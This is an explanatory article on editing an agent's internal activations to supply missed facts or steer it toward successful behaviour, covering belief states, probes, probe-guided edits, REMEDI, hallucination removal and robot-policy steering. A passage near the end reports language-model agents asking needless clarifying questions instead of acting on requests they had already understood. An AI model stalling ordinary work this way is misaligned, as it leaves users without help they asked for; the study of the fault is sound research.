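# Editing an agent's internal picture of its environment to correct what it failed to perceive

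## What it means to correct an agent's picture of its surroundings

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that browses websites for a user. Many current agents are neural networks, which turn an observation into an action through several stages of arithmetic. Most of these agents have an incomplete view of their environment. If the view leaves out something important, the agent can choose the wrong action even when it has the skills the task needs. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct such errors, and some of them change the network's internal record of its surroundings.

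*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car controller at a road junction. At each moment, the controller receives its own position and a reading of the eight squares of road around it, and it outputs go or stop. Another car is at the junction, but the controller does not register it and outputs go. The controller already stops for cars it registers, and lacks only the fact that this one is there. A person who sees the car could set that fact inside the network.

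### The world state and the estimate of it

The world state is how the environment actually is at a given moment. At the junction, it includes the positions of both cars. The controller never receives the world state, only observations, which cover part of the road and are sometimes wrong. This condition is called partial observability, and its usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought that model from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They split the agent into a state estimator, which keeps a running estimate of the world state, and a policy, which picks an action using only that estimate. Even a perfect policy can therefore choose badly when the estimate is wrong.

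The estimate, or belief state, is a probability distribution over possible world states. A single best guess would not be enough, because a lost robot ought to stop and look for a landmark, and a best guess has no room for the information that the robot is lost. After each step the estimator (SE) combines the old belief b, the action a that the agent has just taken and the new observation o into a new belief b′:

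b′ = SE(b, a, o)

Written out for one possible state s′, this is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of s′ before the observation arrives, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. O(s′, a, o), the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state, then raises or lowers that prediction. The denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

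For example, suppose the prediction gives a 20% chance that another car is at the junction. The sensor reports a car in 90% of cases when one is there, and in 5% of cases when none is. A report of "car" then raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), about 82%. A report of "clear" lowers it to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), about 2.6%.

Suppose mud covers the sensor, so that it reports "clear" whatever is on the road. The report then carries no information, so the right belief stays at 20%. The estimator still uses the figures for a clean sensor and arrives at 2.6%. A missing fact can therefore make an estimate confidently wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues guarantee that the belief gives the true probabilities only if the model of the sensor and of how the world changes is correct, and the mud means that condition is not met. Their worked example shows how much a lack of sightings can change a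 belief. A robot in a corridor of four cells starts with a one-third chance of being in the right-most cell, moves east twice without seeing its goal, and ends with a 74% chance of being there.

### Activations, weights and directions

Few neural networks contain a part labelled "state estimator". They contain weights, which are set in training and then stay fixed between inputs, and activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. The network computes in a series of layers, and the activations at one layer form a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction in this activation space is a pattern of change that raises some of the numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions.

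Networks often represent a concept as a direction in their activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the hypothesis that how far the activations extend along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding more of the direction shifts the network's behaviour towards the concept. The survey treats this as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts with a curved or otherwise more complicated form. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so an edit at one layer can affect all later layers.

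In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether recurrent networks form an estimate of the world state when nobody builds one in. A recurrent network carries a list of activations from one time step to the next and updates it using the last action and the new observation, just as the belief update does with the old belief. They trained the networks only to predict future reward, in simulated mazes and on simulated mountain hikes, and compared the activations with a belief that they computed separately. As training went on, the activations shared more information with the belief, and agents whose activations shared more of it also earned more reward. This held for the variables that mattered to the task, while information about irrelevant variables declined. The same limit probably applies to editing.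 If bicycles never affected the reward in training, the controller may have no internal place in which to write "bicycle ahead".

In the common design for language-model agents, by contrast, the agent's software appends every observation and action to one long text, and the model infers the current situation from that text each time it chooses an action (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Isn't Believing*). Any estimate of the situation is then in the activations the model computes while reading. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports such estimates in off-the-shelf models. The models read sequences from a random process with hidden states, and simple linear regressions on their activations recovered the correct belief at each position. These regressions fit better than the same regressions on shuffled or random beliefs.

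### What a probe can show

Those regressions are probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the world state from a network's activations, while the network itself stays frozen. To build one for the car controller, they would run it through many junction scenes, record the activations at its second layer, label each scene by whether another car stood at the junction, and fit a classifier to the pairs. A linear probe has the form

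ŷ = g(Wh + c)

where h is the list of activations, W and c are the numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the resulting score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, W is itself a direction in activation space. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a typical case, a task with a key and a door. Separate probes read the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open from 8,640 activation values at each decision. Every occurrence of a given task state falls either in the training data or in the test data, never in both, so a probe cannot score well by memorising states.

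From here on, an agent's internal belief means what its activations encode about the world state, as read by a probe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses the word this way for language models that play games, and notes that it need not match what philosophers of mind mean by belief. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is present in the activations, but this conclusion needs a check because a flexible probe can do part of the inference itself. One control, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. Sobotka and colleagues instead trained an equally simple model directly on the information in the prompt. It stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the network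 must have done computation that the probe could not. Low accuracy is less informative, because the probe may be too weak to find the property. Researchers still often take it to mean that the property is absent, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

A probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on artificial tasks and found that networks incidentally encode some properties the task does not require. For example, a probe could read "another car is here" from the car controller's second layer even if the next layer, which computes go or stop, gives that information no weight. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing the activations and observing the action. If the action changes, that is evidence of use, but an unchanged action is harder to interpret because the network may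 hold a second copy of the information that the edit did not touch.

### Three faults behind one wrong action

The controller outputs "go" when it should output "stop." At least three faults can cause this error, and each needs a different remedy. To help tell them apart, we can check whether the other car appeared in the input and what a probe reads from the controller's internal state.

In a missed observation, the relevant fact never reached the agent's input. For example, if mud on the sensor hides a car, the input shows an empty road and the probe reads "no car". Better processing of the same input cannot recover the fact, so it has to come from a person or another sensor.

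A neglected observation reaches the agent's input but does not change its internal belief. For example, the sensor reading shows a car, but the probe still reads "no car". Wang and colleagues describe a household agent that observes a knife on a table and then sets off to look for a knife. They attribute such cases to belief inertia, the persistence of an earlier expectation despite new evidence. In the update rule, b′ stays close to what the agent expected, whatever o contains. A remedy has to make the agent use the observation it already has, which requires no new sensor.

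The remaining fault is a belief-action gap, in which the agent fails to act on information that can be read from its own activations. The input shows the car and the probe detects it, but the agent still outputs "go". Sobotka and colleagues distinguish this gap from errors in forming the belief. Writing "car" into the activations where the probe already finds it should do little, because the failure occurs between the estimate and the action.

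The diagnosis depends on where in the network the probe reads. Close to the input, a network's activations still contain a near-copy of the sensor reading, so a probe there will find the car almost regardless of what later layers do with it. An investigator who relied on that probe would mistake a neglected observation for a belief-action gap and start repairing the wrong part of the network. This is one reason Sobotka and colleagues read the middle layers at the last word-piece of the prompt, just before the model chooses its action. Information that affects the choice has to pass through the activations at that position.

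### Where to make the correction, and when it has worked

There are four ways to make a correction. A probe-guided edit changes the activations during a run until a probe's output matches the chosen fact. Steering adds a fixed direction v to the activations h, giving h̃ = h + αv, where α is the edit strength. It usually shifts a general tendency, such as caution, rather than a particular fact. A weight edit changes the network's weights to try to replace one stored fact for all later inputs. A text correction adds the fact to the agent's written input, so it can't be used on the car controller, which doesn't read text.

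A correction succeeds if the agent then takes the right action, its unrelated behaviour stays the same, and the effect lasts exactly as long as the fact remains true.

The right action is the one that suits the actual state of the world. The corrected agent can be compared with the same agent when its sensor works. If the controller would have stopped for a car that the sensor detected, the corrected controller should stop too. Scenes where it would have stopped without the correction, for example because the road ahead was blocked, can't be used to tell whether the correction worked.

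The condition on unrelated behaviour is needed because an edit that made the car stop at every junction would prevent this collision but ruin the controller. A fair test therefore counts the cases that an intervention breaks as well as those it fixes. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues did this in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* for a web-browsing agent that kept trying to use page elements that did not exist, an error it made in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. They strengthened some components of the network and weakened others. Their best setting fixed 8.9% of the wrong actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Valid actions outnumbered wrong ones two to one, so over the whole set these rates would mean about 60 repairs and 34 new errors. Another setting fixed 5.9% and broke 21.7%, which would mean about 40 repairs and 300 new errors.

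The more reliable the agent, the more new errors an always-on intervention causes for each error it repairs. If an agent errs once in a hundred actions and the best of those interventions is always on, the same rates would produce about 9 repairs and 238 new errors over 10,000 actions. For a mostly reliable agent, knowing when to intervene may therefore matter more than the strength of the intervention.

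How long a correction lasts is easy to overlook in a test that ends after one action. If the correction persists after the other car has driven off, the controller waits at an empty junction. If it fades too early, the controller stops briefly and then drives into the car. The four kinds of correction differ in how long they last. A controller without memory recomputes its activations at every step, so an edit to them has to be repeated each time to last. A weight edit lasts until someone reverses it. A sentence added to the agent's input lasts until it is removed, even if it has stopped being true.

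## The case for writing the missing fact into the agent's activations

A probe-guided edit leaves the choice of action to the agent's trained policy. If the network already represents "a car is near" in its activations, and its later layers already make the agent stop when that representation is present, a person can set the representation without specifying the action.

Editing the agent's activations is most useful when a person knows the missing fact but not the right action. Suppose an observer sees a hole in an agent's path but does not know where the agent is going. Taking over the controls would not help, because the observer cannot tell which way round the hole is better, but adding the hole to the agent's internal picture would. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about medicine. A doctor could overrule a program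 that classifies chest X-rays, but the relation between individual findings and the final classification may be complicated and unknown to the doctor. If the doctor corrects the findings instead, the program can recompute the classification. In both cases, the person can correct the network without retraining it or giving it an input channel for advice.

### Human-assisted decision-making

Tucker and colleagues call this problem human-assisted decision-making. Several agents train together to maximise a shared reward, and no person takes part. Each agent i learns a policy πᵢ that turns its own observation oᵢ into an action. Afterwards a person with a separate observation, o_H, joins agent 1. The task is to find a hybrid policy H that chooses

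a₁ = H(o_H, o₁, π₁)

so as to maximise the reward while the other agents keep their original policies.

This definition doesn't specify how H should combine the two observations, so letting the person dictate every action would satisfy it. Tucker and colleagues instead propose writing o_H into the activations that π₁ computes from o₁. People who supervise automated systems usually watch the output and decide when to intervene. In this method, the person supplies an observation and the agent still makes the decision.

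### From a probe to an edit

The technique began as a way to study language models. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses grammatical structure. One of their sentences was "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". "Were" fits if she saw both of them falling, and "was" fits if she saw the boy while the dog was falling. They trained probes to predict the grammatical structure from the activations, changed the activations until a probe's output matched one of the readings, and let the model fill in the blank. Edits made with a probe for the distance between words in the grammatical tree shifted the model's choice towards the verb that suited the new reading, but edits made with a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. The 2022 work applied the same procedure to agents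 to try to change their behaviour.

The experimenters start with a frozen agent and a probe that reads the activations h at one layer. For the car controller, this was the second layer.

When the controller later misses a car, they compute a loss L, which measures how far the probe's output is from the true fact s′. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, tells them how quickly L would rise as each activation rises. They leave the probe's weights alone and move the activations a small step δ against the gradient, then repeat:

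h′ ← h′ − δ ∇L(probe(h′), s′)

The optimization stops after a fixed number of steps or once the loss falls below 0.001. The agent's remaining layers then compute an action from the edited activations h′ as they would from ordinary ones.

Tucker and colleagues write this update with a plus sign. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update as written would push the activations away from the true fact. The plus sign is almost certainly a mistake, because Tucker, Qian and Levy describe the original method as gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient, and the 2022 experiments used a standard optimiser that does the same.

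A linear probe allows an exact answer to the question of how little one can change. Let p be the probe's list of weights, so that its score is the dot product h·p: multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. Suppose the probe's output becomes "car" when the score reaches a target a. Any movement at right angles to p leaves the score unchanged and is wasted, so the shortest route runs along p itself. Moving by t times p raises the score by t|p|², where |p|² is the sum of the squared weights. Choosing t to cover exactly the shortfall gives

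h′ = h + p · max(0, a − h·p) / |p|²

The maximum makes the edit zero when the score already meets the target. For example, let h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and a = 8. The score is 3, so it has to rise by 5. Since |p|² = 25, the edit adds 5/25 of p, or (0.6, 0.8), which gives h′ = (1.6, 0.8). The new score is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, and the activations have moved by a distance of 1.

This has the same form as steering, with p as the direction, except that the strength depends on how far the current activations are from the target. The gradient edit follows the same line when the probe is linear and has one output, because ∇L is then always a multiple of p. If the probe has several layers, the gradient changes direction from point to point, so the path can bend.

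### When the edit changes the wrong copy

An edit can give the probe the desired output without changing the agent's action. Suppose a controller encodes "car" in two activations that always have the same value, but its next layer reads only the first. With no car in view, h = (0, 0). A probe would be equally accurate using either activation, and training happens to give it the weights (0, 1). The smallest edit that raises the probe's score to 1 changes h to (0, 1). The probe now outputs "car", but the controller still outputs "go".

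Tucker and colleagues call this redundant encoding and address it with a dropout probe. While the probe trains, dropout sets a random selection of its inputs to zero, with a new selection for each batch. A probe that depends on one copy fails whenever dropout removes that copy, so training pushes it to use both. In the example, its weights might become (½, ½). The same formula then gives h′ = (1, 1), so the edit reaches the copy that the controller uses. The experimenters turn dropout off when they make the edit.

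To check whether real networks hold such copies, they estimated mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They measured it in nats, where the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. One of their agents had a memory of 128 numbers. Each half of this memory carried about 0.7 nats about the obstacles around the agent, and the whole carried about 0.8. If the halves held separate information, the whole would carry 1.4, so about 0.6 nats appear in both:

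0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6

The paper overstates this result by treating it as proof of redundancy. The estimates come from a neural network that searches for a lower bound on the true value. If the estimate falls further short for the whole memory than for the halves, the overlap looks larger than it is.

Better evidence comes from a case where adding dropout to the probe changed the conclusion. In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy found that edits had little effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions, even though the probe confirmed that the encoded grammar had changed. They suggested that this model might not use grammar. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on a question-answering BERT with dropout probes, and the model's answers followed the edited grammar. Setting the correct grammatical structure in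 the fourth layer also improved the model's answers, without retraining, on 288 questions written for the study, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"

The same study tested two other versions of BERT, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. No edit with any probe shifted their predictions by more than one percentage point, so dropout probes don't produce an effect in every network. Dropout probes made better edits than ordinary probes but were slightly worse at predicting grammar, so the most accurate probe may not be the best one for editing.

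With dropout, an edit changes every activation that carries the fact, including some that the policy may never use. At the highest dropout rates, pushing the probe's loss very low made the question-answering model worse again. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues suspect that these edits produced off-distribution activations, which the network would not produce on any ordinary input.

### Results in small worlds

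Tucker and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, training five sets of networks from scratch for each. The main results were as follows.

| Test | Measure | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, one car's view of nearby cars masked | Trials without a collision | 86% | Over 99% |
| Lost child | Parent reaches child | 0% | Nearly 80% |
| Blindfolded parent | Parent reaches child | About 50% | Higher |
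| Lost child and blindfolded parent | Parent reaches child | 0% | 72% |
| Image classifier, linear probe | Correct labels | About 51% | 53–54% |

At the junction, the experimenters masked every nearby car in one controller's input and left the other controller intact. At every time step, they used 50 gradient steps to edit the faulty controller's activations to match the true state of the road. This restored the collision rate the controllers had with working sensors. The paper does not count needless stops separately, so the collision rate does not show whether the edits also made the car too cautious.

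In this test, it would have been simpler to put the masked car back into the controller's input, which would have restored normal performance by definition. The experiment shows that editing the activations can correct for the missing car, but not that it works better than correcting the input. Any advantage would have to come from cases where the missing fact is hard to write into the input, such as when the input is a camera image.

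The lost child task is a stronger test. Two agents, a parent and a child, share a five-by-five grid. The child cannot move and observes its own position only at the first step. The parent observes the squares around it, and the pair earns a reward only if the parent is on the child's square when the episode ends after 20 steps. Each square has a 10% chance of holding an obstacle, and hitting one stops the parent for the rest of the episode. Trained pairs always succeeded because the child sent signals about its position in a code that emerged during training.

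The experimenters placed the child in one corner but gave it the coordinates of another, so the parent never found the child. When they edited the child's activations to encode its true position, the parent reached it in nearly 80% of episodes. General caution could not produce this result, since the parent had to finish on one particular square out of 25. The edit must have changed the child's signals in a way the parent's policy could use. The experimenters did not have to decode those signals to make the correction, which is the advantage claimed for this method.

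In the blindfolded version, the parent's input showed no obstacles, and the parent hit one in about half of the episodes. Marking the obstacles in its activations reduced the collisions. The person making this edit would not need to know where the child was or which way around an obstacle was better. When both agents had faulty input, editing both raised the success rate from 0% to 72%, so corrections in two networks could work together.

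The gain for the image classifier was small. The network sorted pictures into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, and the edit supplied only the broader category, animal or vehicle. With a linear probe, accuracy rose from about 51% to 53%, and dropout brought it to 54%. A two-layer probe did much better than a linear one, while a three-layer probe gave a smaller benefit. Someone who knows that a picture shows an animal could instead cross out the four vehicle labels and take the best remaining answer. The paper does not compare the edit with this shortcut, so it is unclear whether editing the activations works any better.

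Dropout mattered less consistently than the theory suggests. At the junction, rates from 0 to 0.8 all worked equally well and a rate of 0.9 reduced success to 94%, even though the fact was estimated to be redundantly encoded there too. For the lost child, small amounts of dropout made brief edits less effective, while rates above 0.5 helped. So we can't use redundancy to predict whether an ordinary probe will fail.

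These worlds are tiny, and each fact fits in a few numbers. The experimenters took the true facts from the simulator, so the results do not cover corrections from a person who is late, unsure or wrong. Every faulty parent-child episode started with the child in the upper right corner and the parent in the lower left, so the experiments tested one position correction thoroughly and no others. Edits usually had to continue over several steps, although two steps were enough in the lost-child case with a dropout rate of 0.9.

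Similar edits have worked in games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a network whose predicted Othello moves changed to match edits to its internal board, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Most attempts to correct mistakes in larger networks involve language and images.

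### A fact that the prompt already contains

Language models sometimes contradict what they have just read. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, give the example of a prompt that mentions Anita's law office, which the model continues by describing Anita as a nurse. This is a neglected observation. Their method, REMEDI, writes the fact into the activations at Anita's name:

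h′ = h_name + W h_fact + b

h_fact is the average of the model's activations over the words that state the fact. REMEDI learns W and b, which convert an encoding of "has a law office" into a change that can be applied to the activations for a name.

Tucker's method trains a probe to recognise a fact and then uses the probe's gradient to write it. REMEDI instead trains the edit itself, adjusting W and b so that the edited model gives a higher probability to the right continuation, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the words between the edit and that continuation. This handles redundant copies of the fact more directly than dropout does, because editing an unused copy would not improve the output, and training would discard that edit.

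The main test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and one sentence from each of 5,000 real biographies. Given the sentence and a first name, the model had to rank 28 occupations. It ranked the right one first in 55% of cases, and in 71% after an edit that drew only on the sentence already in the prompt. One sentence described a woman who specialises in treating injured limbs in children, and the edit changed the model's top choice from physical therapist to surgeon.

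Hernandez and colleagues also removed the sentence from the prompt, so the model missed the observation instead of neglecting it. Accuracy fell to 5%. Writing the encoded sentence into the activations at the name raised it to 66%, close to the accuracy with the sentence in the prompt.

Some of this gain may come from training the edit. W and b were trained on 5,000 biographies labelled with the correct occupation, while GPT-J had no training on the task. The edit may therefore add information about which words go with which jobs, as well as making an existing fact more prominent. A fairer comparison would train a simple classifier or GPT-J itself on the same 5,000 examples.

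A further test measured whether the model would accept false facts, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. When the new fact was placed before the prompt, the model preferred it to the old one in 80.2% of cases. With REMEDI, the figure was 98.2%, and the model's statements about other people and places did not change. GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions, so the gap is weak evidence about current models, which make much better use of their prompts.

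The edit also changed more about its subject than the sentence did. Hernandez and colleagues compared the model's descriptions of each subject before and after the change, and the similarity score was 24.8 with REMEDI and 40.5 with the sentence. After an edit saying that the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked in opera, the model described him as a composer born in Venice. The researchers note that opera is associated more with Italy than with Switzerland, where Euler came from. An agent needs to draw such inferences for "a car is near" to affect its driving. But an edit that leads the model to give Euler a false birthplace might also give the agent false details about the car.

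Correcting a model's neglect of a fact requires detecting it first. REMEDI can help by comparing the activations at a name with the change it would make if the fact were missing. It predicted which facts in the prompt the model would fail to use with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on labelled mistakes reached 0.93. Detection is useful even without an edit. *MCAIR* (2026) uses a probe on an agent's activations to decide when to intervene, then makes the correction with a prompt.

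### Removing objects that are not there

An agent's picture of its surroundings can also contain too much. Vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text, often describe objects that the image does not show. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, remove these objects from the activations. Such a model turns an image into a series of activation lists, each of which corresponds to a patch of the image in one of the two models they tested. Let k be one of these lists, and let t be the model's own activations for the name of the unwanted object, such as "fork". Wherever k·t is above zero, their ProjectAway method makes the change

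k′ = k − α (k·t / |t|²) t

With α = 1, this is the smallest linear edit in reverse. It lowers the score k·t to exactly zero and changes nothing else. The values that worked best were higher, 1.5 for the model InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which push the score past zero to −0.5 and −2.5 times its original value. An edit that just reaches the target may therefore be too weak to have the full effect. At very high α, though, the captions became nonsense and left out the real objects as well.

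When the experimenters specified which objects were hallucinated, the method removed 83% of them from InstructBLIP's captions and 86% from LLaVA's, editing out one object at a time. The same edit removed only 16% and 7% of the objects that were in the image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated object leaves a weaker trace in the activations than a real one. Because attempts to delete a real object usually fail, the method tolerates mistakes about which objects are hallucinated.

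It also means the result does not carry over directly to the junction. Deleting a faint impression of a fork may be much easier than adding a car when the whole input suggests an empty road. Jiang and colleagues expect that adding t would insert an object, but they left this for future work. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives a small demonstration, using a network that predicts what an agent will see next and has a separate activation for each named object. Setting "moka pot" to absent and "pan" to present made the pots fade from the predicted image and a pan appear. The example does not test whether an agent would act on the changed prediction.

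In practice nobody will be there to list the false objects, so Jiang and colleagues had the method find them by looking for objects whose names received a low probability in the model's image activations. Deleting these objects cut the number of hallucinated objects across 500 images from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%) and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA (23.8%). Without an outside observer, the method can only correct errors when the network's activations already contain evidence against them, so it would not help a controller whose sensor is covered in mud.

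Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut errors further with a successor method, described in *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models*. They compared activations for clear images with activations for noisy versions of the same images, in which hallucinations are more common, and trained an editor to shift activations from the noisy kind towards the clear kind. A small additional network controls whether each piece of the caption is edited. In LLaVA, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.3% to 30.2%, compared with 42.0% for ProjectAway, and scores on two general tests barely changed. Editing every piece gave almost the same result, 30.4%, but required over a third more computation.

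The newer editor's gain came with less control over the content of the edit. ProjectAway removes a named object, so a person can tell what the edit changes in the model's picture of the scene. The newer editor pushes away from hallucination in general, which makes it closer to steering. Using both together reduced the share to 27.6%, so each probably corrects some errors that the other misses.

### Networks that do not respond to the correction

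The argument for these edits assumes that the network's later layers use the representation that the person changes. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found that this was false for some language-model agents. Their agents received requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now" with a list of three items. Often only one item fitted, but the agent still asked which draft the user meant. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the request was ambiguous and another to predict whether the agent was about to ask.

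In four of the five model families, the first probe showed that the agent's internal belief was correct even when it asked the needless question. Editing that belief in either direction had no effect. Editing along the second probe's direction turned 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions, depending on the family, while random directions changed at most one case in 74. The edit again had to overshoot. In four families, moving the activations to the average for agents that acted directly fixed only 12–20% of cases, and the full effect came from moving them twice as far.

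These agents had no missing fact, so they are a poor match for the junction. But they show that a belief can be readable without influencing the action, and that the edit that works may be to the decision rather than the belief. Whoever makes that edit must already know that the agent should act, which loses part of the advantage of supplying only a fact. The agent still chose the right item without further help once the edit had made it act.

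Laguna and colleagues met the same obstacle in image classifiers and looked for a way to remove it. Their edit extends the smallest-change idea to any probe q. Given the concepts c′ that a person has corrected, it looks for new activations z′ that minimise

λ L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first term measures how far the probe's output is from the correction, and the second measures how far the activations have moved. A larger λ gives more weight to the correction. They then define a network's intervenability as the average amount by which such edits reduce the error of its final prediction. A value of zero means that correcting the concepts does not improve the output on average.

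Edits improved the predictions of an ordinary network trained to classify animal photographs, but not those of one trained on chest X-rays, even though correcting the X-ray concepts came close to giving the network the answer. That network had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were mostly the individual findings.

Laguna and colleagues remedied this with some extra training. They edited the activations for a small set of labelled images to match the true concepts, then trained only the layers after that point to predict the right answer from the edited activations. The X-ray network then responded to corrections. Even without corrections, its score for separating normal from abnormal X-rays rose slightly, from 0.789 to 0.808, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of everyday photographs, the corresponding score fell only slightly,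 from 0.879 to 0.873.

This claim is weaker than the one the case began with. A trained network may represent a fact and still need preparation before anyone can correct the network through that representation. After this one-time preparation, people can make a different correction for each image. The evidence so far concerns single classifications, whereas an agent would have to respond correctly over many steps, in situations that partly result from its own earlier actions.

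Designers can also build networks to accept corrections. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its output from that list alone, so correcting a concept always changes the input to the final decision. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested such corrections on image classifiers by raising the activations for the concepts present in each picture. As a control, it made the same number of changes but shuffled which concept went with which activation. The benefit depended on the correct pairing, so it came from the content of the corrections and not from disturbing the activations.

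Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the design to agents and ask which concepts are worth including. A concept matters if, without it, the agent would confuse two situations that call for different actions. Their example has four cells in a ring. The agent can stay or move one cell, and it earns a reward in cells 1 and 3. If its only concept is whether the cell number is even, it can stay in the odd cells and leave the even ones, and it earns 9.5 on average. If its only concept is whether it is in cell 3, it can't tell cells 1, 2 and 4 apart, so it leaves cell 1 when it should stay, and it earns 9.1. Even if a person corrected this second concept perfectly at every step, the agent would still make that mistake.

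Raman and colleagues developed an algorithm that selects concepts by this standard, and its choices made human corrections more effective in simulated tasks and healthcare environments. Designers still have to list the candidate concepts before they train the agent. If "another car is near" is not on the list, nobody can correct it later. Researchers can, however, train a probe for a new fact after the agent is finished, provided the network represents and uses that fact.

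## The case for pushing activations toward those of successful runs

Someone can write a missing fact into an agent's activations only if they know which fact is missing. Often they don't. They may watch a robot fail to put a bowl on a plate in seven of ten tries and be unable to tell what it got wrong. Knowing which runs failed can be enough for steering. Researchers record the activations during successful and failed runs, find a direction that separates the two groups, and push the activations in later runs along it toward the successful group.

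Most of this work is on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The model π0.5, used in most of the studies below, combines a vision-language model with a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert refines random numbers over ten steps into a short sequence of movements. A related type, the world-action model, also predicts what the cameras will see next.

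### Why occasional success matters

Robot policies become less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, but they often still succeed on some attempts. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) infer from this that such a policy may have kept some of the computation it needs for the task. If so, a small push to its activations might make it use that computation more often.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, make the stronger claim that the model's activations already hold the information needed to succeed, but the action expert fails to use it. If so, many robot errors would be belief-action gaps. Their method filters the activations, keeping patterns typical of successful runs and damping those typical of failed ones. On ten long household tasks, a filter built from 15 runs per task raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 80%. Fine-tuning the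 model's weights on the same runs gave a success rate of 40%. Fifteen runs per task were evidently too few to teach the skill, so the gain from steering probably came from skill the policy already had.

Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, put the idea into mathematics. If p(a) is the probability that the policy produces the movement a, steering changes it to

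p′(a) = p(a) × f(a)

where f(a) is a finite number. A movement with zero probability stays at zero, so steering can make a rare movement common but cannot invent one. This is less of a restriction than it sounds. A model that starts from Gaussian noise gives almost every movement some tiny probability, including movements it would never make in practice.

An agent can also succeed occasionally by luck. A robot that always reaches to the left will succeed whenever the bowl happens to be on the left. The difference between its successful and failed runs then reflects where the bowl was, so steering toward the successful runs won't help the robot find it. Steering also can't recover information that the sensors never captured. If mud blocks the car controller's sensor, the controller's activations are the same whether or not a car is coming, so no direction can separate the two cases.

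### Building a direction and applying it

The simplest steering direction is a difference of averages. If r is the list of activations at one place in the network, then

v = (average r in successful runs) − (average r in failed runs)

For example, if two activations average (3, 1) in successful runs and (1, 2) in failed ones, v is (2, −1). Adding v raises the first activation and lowers the second.

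The alternative is to train a linear probe to predict failure and use its weights as the direction, along which the predicted probability of failure rises. This direction can differ from the difference of averages because the probe tends to give less weight to activations that vary widely within both groups.

Lei and colleagues tried both and preferred the classifier. They labelled every moment of a successful run as success. In a failed run, they started the failure label when the robot's gripper first left the region it had moved through in the successful runs. The classifier may therefore learn to detect that the arm has strayed, which could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause.

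With either direction as v, they changed the activations as follows:

r′ = r + sα (|r| / |v|) v

The ratio |r| / |v| rescales v to the length of r, so a strength α of 0.1 moves the activations by a tenth of their own length in any layer. The sign s is +1 or −1 and sets whether the push is along v or against it.

The researchers also had to choose which activations to push. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers, and each layer holds ten lists of 1,024 activations, one list for each movement in the planned sequence. A run of 30 decisions, each refined in ten steps, produces about 55 million activations. Testing every list in every layer on a robot would take far too long, so the researchers trained a classifier for each one. In each layer, they then steered the list whose classifier best separated success from failure on held-out runs, and only at the last refinement step.

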